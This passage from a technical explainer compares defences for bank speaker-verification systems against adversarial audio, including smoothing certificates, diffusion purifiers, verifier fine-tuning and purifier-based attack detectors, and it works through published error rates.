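The formula above applies to systems that choose among classes, whereas a verifier compares a score with a threshold. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) concluded that these certificates do not suit systems that compare embeddings, because such systems return a label without a probability. Its speaker experiments used an ordinary classification network instead.

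That obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because the proof needs only vote shares. A bank could hold the customer's stored embedding and the threshold fixed, score many noisy copies of the call, and count how many pass. There are only two possible outcomes, accept and reject, so p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the share of copies that support the majority decision. With noise of 0.01 and 99% agreement, the radius is again 0.023. For a borderline caller with 60% agreement, it is only 0.0025.

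Each such certificate covers one recording, one claimed identity and one threshold. It doesn't show that the decision is right, since a verifier that rejected everybody would be perfectly stable. To guarantee a maximum error rate, researchers would have to count a trial as correct only if the majority decision is right and the radius exceeds the attacker's limit. They would also have to fix the threshold in advance, so the result would be guaranteed maximum rates of false acceptance and false rejection, not an EER.

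The bank could average the scores of the noisy copies instead of counting votes, but the guarantee would be weaker. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so (1 + score) / 2 lies between 0 and 1 and can take the place of a probability. Suppose an impostor's average score is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.40. These become 0.55 and 0.70, and

R = 0.01 · ( Φ⁻¹(0.70) − Φ⁻¹(0.55) ) ≈ 0.004

This is about a sixth of the radius from a vote with 99% agreement. An average of 0.10 could come from scores that vary widely, and the proof has to allow for that.

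Another approach is to certify the embedding itself. A limit on how far an attacker can move the embedding would also limit how much its score against any stored embedding can change, whatever the threshold. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) cites center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein's method for functions that return a list of numbers, as a speaker embedding network does. Researchers have also begun to certify speaker systems directly, as in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, which is cited in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026).

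*Representation Matters* also warns that certified radii from different audio systems may not be comparable, because a certificate covers only changes to the signal or features that the noise was added to. Adding noise to acoustic features can give a large radius that guarantees little against changes to the waveform. For the same reason, order matters when a defender combines purifiers. The certificate covers the incoming call if he adds noise before running a codec, but only the codec's output if he runs the codec first. In the second case, a tiny change to the call could push the codec to different codebook entries and change its output by far more than the radius.

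## Can the cost to honest users be reduced?

Yes, but every remedy has a drawback. It is easy to keep purified speech away from human listeners, but harder to reduce the verifier's errors. Training the purifier for the verifier helps, and retraining the verifier can too. Adjusting the purification strength for each recording brought no benefit in a 2026 test. Using the purifier only to detect attacks may help honest users most, but the bank then turns some honest callers away.

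### Give the verifier its own copy

A bank can purify a copy of each incoming recording for the verifier and keep the original for its call-centre staff and its archive. PnP-Diff's low PESQ score of 1.43 would then not matter, because nobody would have to listen to its output. The bank would also have no reason to add the denoiser that raised PESQ to 3.27 but appeared to increase verification errors.

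This requires little more than some storage. It won't work if the purifier runs on a device that can send only one stream. It also doesn't reduce false rejections, which depend on the verifier's copy. The other remedies address those errors.

### Train the purifier for the verifier

PnP-Diff caused fewer errors on unattacked speech than ordinary noise of the same strength because Bai and colleagues trained it with a verifier in the loop. A network predicts a noise pattern for each recording, and the purifier mixes it with random noise:

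noise = λ · (predicted pattern) + √(1 − λ²) · (random noise)

With λ = 0.7, each part supplies about half of the noise power, provided both start with equal power. (The published formula scales the predicted pattern to a total length of 1, which would make it negligible beside random noise over thousands of samples. The software presumably scales it differently.)

For each training recording x, a program computes an attacked version and purifies both. A fixed verifier turns the results into embeddings, and training adjusts the noise predictor to reduce

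max(0, 0.9 − sim(x, x̂)) + max(0, 0.9 − sim(x, x̂_adv)) + γ · E

Here x̂ and x̂_adv are the purified unattacked and attacked recordings, sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings to that of x, E is the total energy of the noise in both, and γ is a small weight (0.01 worked well). If the similarities are 0.93 and 0.80, the first penalty is zero and the second is 0.10, so the optimization focuses almost entirely on repairing the attacked recording.

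The first penalty is zero for any change that keeps the similarity above 0.9, so it only partly protects honest users. The formula also includes no comparison between speakers, so it doesn't penalise small changes that make an impostor's speech more similar to a customer's. It weights attacked and unattacked speech equally, although most callers are honest. A bank could increase the weight on unattacked speech, but this would probably reduce protection against attacks.

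Bai and colleagues tested PnP-Diff, which was trained with ECAPA-TDNN, on three other verifiers to see whether the learned noise also suits them. They computed a new 50-step MI-FGSM attack for each one.

| Verifier | Unattacked EER, no purifier | Unattacked EER, PnP-Diff | Attacked EER, no purifier | Attacked EER, PnP-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 1.25% | 1.75% | 69.35% | 4.45% |
| CAM++ | 0.85% | 1.20% | 65.20% | 2.90% |
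| ResNet | 0.70% | 1.00% | 69.95% | 0.70% |
| SimAMResNet | 0.20% | 0.35% | 57.45% | 0.70% |

PnP-Diff's protection clearly carries over to the other three verifiers, but it is less clear whether its advantage over random noise does, because Bai and colleagues tested only PnP-Diff on them. About half of PnP-Diff's noise is random, so random noise alone might have protected them nearly as well. All four verifiers also use the same 80-band features, so a verifier that works directly from the waveform would be a harder test.

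Using a better verifier may also reduce errors for honest users. In the table, SimAMResNet with PnP-Diff had an error rate of 0.35% on unattacked speech, compared with 1.25% for ECAPA-TDNN without a purifier. However, SimAMResNet has 50.2 million parameters to ECAPA-TDNN's 6.4 million, and it was trained on a different and very large collection of speech.

### Guide the reconstruction with text or a spectrogram

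A purifier that rebuilds speech must estimate what the noise has covered, and extra information can narrow the possibilities. DAP's diffusion model uses the incoming recording's mel spectrogram as a guide, which may be one reason DAP raised the unattacked EER so little, to 1.65%. But on an attacked call, that spectrogram contains traces of the perturbation. DAP was also the weakest purifier against MI-FGSM.

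A transcript is a safer guide for a purifier because most of these attacks barely change the words. The 50-step MI-FGSM attack changed only 4.69% of the words in Whisper's output. Bai and colleagues describe a 2024 method, textual-driven adversarial purification, that adds text to the guidance of a diffusion purifier. It is still slow because it removes noise step by step. Another 2024 method, two-stage diffusion-based purification, saves time by working on a compact representation of the mel spectrogram, but it then needs a vocoder to produce a waveform, which Bai and colleagues report lowers the sound quality.

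The 2025 purifier MDD fills in hidden parts of the spectrogram with the help of an automatic transcript. Its results show that a transcript can do little to preserve the speaker's identity. Bai and colleagues trained six versions that hid different shares of the spectrogram.

| Share of spectrogram hidden | Unattacked EER | Attacked EER |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
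| 25% | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 27.6% |
| 75% | 40.6% | 43.4% |
| 100% | 49.4% | 50.0% |

When the whole spectrogram was hidden, the verifier did no better than chance. The transcript records the caller's words but not her voice, so the purifier can restore her voice only from the parts of the spectrogram it keeps. The advantage of hiding 10% instead of nothing is uncertain. All the error rates are multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 trials of each kind, so 4.0% and 6.0% would be about 20 and 30 errors. Bai and colleagues also report no version without the transcript, so their results don't show how much the text helped.

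### Train the verifier on purified speech

A defender can also train the verifier on purified speech instead of making that speech more natural. Joshi and colleagues did this in their 2021 identification tests, with 40 speakers and 1,283 test recordings. One of their purifiers was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses the acoustic features into a short random code and rebuilds them from it. They fine-tuned the identification system (continued its training) with the VAE in place. For the noise defence, they fine-tuned it on speech with random noise of up to 0.3.

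The table shows the share of speakers that the system identified correctly. The attacks are iterative, with limits of 0.001 and 0.01 per sample.

| Purifier | Attacker's gradients | Fine-tuned? | No attack | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Approximate | No | 90.8% | 71.4% | 34.2% |
| VAE | Approximate | Yes | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% |
| VAE | Exact | No | 91.6% | 22.3% | 4.1% |
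| VAE | Exact | Yes | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% |
| Noise of 0.2 | Exact | No | 87.3% | 85.3% | 82.2% |
| Noise of 0.2 | Exact | Yes | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

(The VAE draws a new random code each time, which probably explains why its accuracy without an attack differs slightly between the rows for approximate and exact gradients.)

Fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy lost on unattacked speech. With the VAE, mistakes fell from about 118 to about 14. The VAE's output must therefore still have contained much of the information that seemed lost, in a form the original system had not learned to use.

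Fine-tuning for noise also improved accuracy under attack, but fine-tuning for the VAE lowered it in three of the four attacked cases in the table. This may be because a system that extracts more detail from the VAE's output also picks up more of the perturbation. Adding noise of 0.2 before the VAE restored most of the protection. Accuracy was 94.2% at a perturbation limit of 0.01, even against attacks using exact gradients, but accuracy on unattacked speech fell to 95.2%.

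These gains may be smaller in verification. The identification system was trained on other recordings of the same 40 people it had to recognise, whereas a bank's verifier has to work for customers who enrol after it is trained. Fine-tuning also gives up purification's main practical advantage, that the verifier doesn't have to change. Embeddings from the original and fine-tuned networks are not comparable, so the bank would have to recompute every stored embedding from the original enrolment recordings or ask its customers to enrol again.

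### Purify the enrolment recording too

A milder change is to purify the enrolment recording as well and leave the verifier unchanged, so that both embeddings come from purified speech. Whether this helps depends on how consistently the purifier changes a voice. Suppose purification shifts each embedding in a direction unrelated to the voices, leaving it with a similarity of 0.92 to the original. Before purification, two recordings of the same speaker score 0.64, and recordings of different speakers score 0.10.

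| What the bank purifies | Same speaker | Different speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recording | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Test recording only | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Both, with one direction for everybody | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Both, with one direction for each speaker | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Both, with a new random direction each time | 0.54 | 0.08 |

If purification shifts every recording's embedding in the same direction, purifying both the enrollment and test recordings raises all the scores without changing their order. The equal error rate (EER) stays the same, and only the threshold needs to change. If the direction is random, purifying both recordings does more harm than purifying one. Purifying both helps most when the purifier shifts each voice the same way every time but shifts different voices in different ways.

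A codec might behave partly like this, since it adds no randomness of its own. But Thakur and colleagues' codec tests, which seem to have processed both recordings, showed no such gain. If the purifier adds noise instead, the bank could average the enrolment embeddings of several noisy copies, which would cancel much of the random movement on the enrolment side.

### Choose the strength for each recording

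If most callers are honest, purifying every call at the strength needed for an attack seems unnecessary. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed varying the amount of noise added to each input. A pretrained diffusion model estimates how much correction the input needs to resemble clean data. A larger correction suggests an attack, so the input gets more noise. This improved accuracy on two standard image datasets, both with and without an attack.

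It did not help speaker verification when Bai and colleagues added it to AudioPure. Neither the errors on unattacked speech nor the protection improved:

| Measure | AudioPure, one step | AudioPure, adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked EER | 2.90% | 2.95% |
| Attacked EER, MI-FGSM (pooled) | 3.58% | 3.85% |
| FAKEBOB success rate | 2.87% | 3.20% |
| Processing time per second of speech | 0.050 s | 1.085 s |

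The differences in error rates could all be due to chance. But the adaptive version took more than twenty times as long, which chance can't explain, and it ran slower than real time even on a powerful graphics processor.

One likely reason is that AudioPure's mildest setting, a single step, adds noise of about 0.01. If the adaptive version had to use at least one step, it could not add less. Even allowing less noise would not eliminate the harm to honest users, since fixed noise of 0.005 still raised the EER on unattacked speech from 1.25% to 2.20%.

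With speech, it is also hard to tell which recordings need more added noise. The perturbations in these tests are typically more than 30 decibels below the speech, while traffic or a television behind an honest caller can be much louder than the perturbations. A system that adds noise according to how clean a recording is overall might therefore add more for an honest caller on a noisy street than for an attacker with a studio recording. An attacker who knows the rule could also shape the perturbation so that the recording still scores as clean.

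*MANI-Pure* (2025), a later paper on images, describes sample-specific methods as largely fixed or heuristic, and instead varies the noise across frequency regions. For speech, this could preserve the faint upper frequencies that ordinary noise masks first, but an attacker who knew about this defense would then have a reason to put the perturbation there.

### Use the purifier only as a detector

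A detector compares each call's score before and after purification and rejects the call if the score shifts by more than a set limit. If the call passes, the verifier uses the original recording, so purification adds no distortion for honest callers.

Detecting attacks by how much purification changes the score can work even when the purifier doesn't undo the attack. Suppose an attack raises an impostor's score from 0.10 to 0.75, and purification lowers it to 0.45, still above the acceptance threshold of 0.40. The score has moved by 0.30, while an honest caller's might move by 0.03, so the detector rejects the impostor. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* reports such a case. The EER under attack was still 65.75% after the vocoder, too high for it to be useful as a purifier, but checking the change in score detected 97.56% of attacks when the limit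 was set to flag 1% of unattacked recordings.

Defenders set the limit using unattacked recordings alone. The share of those recordings that exceeds it is the false alarm rate.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues combined six purifiers: two vocoders, the codec Encodec and random noise at three levels. They fitted a statistical model to the six shifts, one per purifier, of unattacked recordings and rejected any recording whose combination of shifts was too unlikely under the model. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports better results in the same test with one codec, DAC. The table compares these detectors with MDD and PnP-Diff, which were tested with a different verifier and attack.

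| Purifier in the detector | Attacks detected, 1% false alarms | Attacks detected, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder (2021) | 97.56% | 93.89% |
| Six purifiers (2023) | 98.63% | 97.13% |
| DAC codec (2024) | 99.32% | 98.29% |
| MDD (2025) | 94.10% | – |
| PnP-Diff (2026) | 96.60% | – |

(The 2025 paper on MDD gives 98.0% at a false alarm rate of 10% and 96.9% at 5%. The figure for 1% comes from the 2026 paper.)

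Wu and colleagues also counted how many impostors got past both the detector and the verifier. Without a defence, about 95% of attacked impostor recordings succeeded. With the six purifiers, 0.17% succeeded at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 0.78% succeeded at a rate of 0.1%. The EER on the unattacked recordings that passed the detector stayed at 2.88%.

That unchanged EER does not count the honest callers the detector rejected. For a bank with 100,000 honest calls a day, a false alarm rate of 1% means 1,000 rejected callers. Based on the 2026 comparison, purifying every call with PnP-Diff would add about 500 false rejections, though it would also let in more ordinary impostors. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would reject 100 honest callers, fewer than PnP-Diff would add. At the 5% rate in the MDD paper, it would reject 5,000, more than any purifier in the main 2026 comparison.

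A very low false alarm rate is hard to set reliably. The VoxCeleb1 test list has 37,720 trials, so a rate of 0.1% depends on about 38 of them, and 0.01%, the lowest rate Wu and colleagues tried, depends on about four. The right limit may differ for another verifier or telephone network. False alarms may also keep affecting the same people. For example, a purifier that adds noise at a fixed level will usually change the scores of quiet speakers more than those of loud ones.

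Fainter attacks are harder to detect. At a 1% false alarm rate, Chen and colleagues' detector found 99.32% of attacks that could change each audio sample by up to 15 units, but only 90.97% of those limited to 5 units. With no defence, the fainter attack still raised the EER to about 74%.

All these detection rates come from attacks computed against the verifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector has to find a perturbation that scores high both before and after purification, so that the score barely changes. This is harder than fooling the verifier alone but may be possible. In the 2026 tests, some recordings computed to defeat PnP-Diff also fooled the verifier when Bai and colleagues removed the purifier.

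Detection also does little to help a customer when an attacker has tampered with her own call. If malicious software on her phone adds a perturbation to lock her out, a detector that rejects the call still locks her out, which is why Joshi and colleagues call detection a form of denial of service.

A bank could instead purify only the calls that the detector flags, then run the verifier on the purified version. With 1% false alarms, the verifier would use the original recordings for 99% of honest callers and purified ones for the other 1%. Even if it rejected 30% of that second group, the detector's false alarms would lead the bank to turn away 300 honest callers a day instead of 1,000. This would weaken security, because flagged attackers would also get a second chance, so the purifier would have to be strong enough to stop them.
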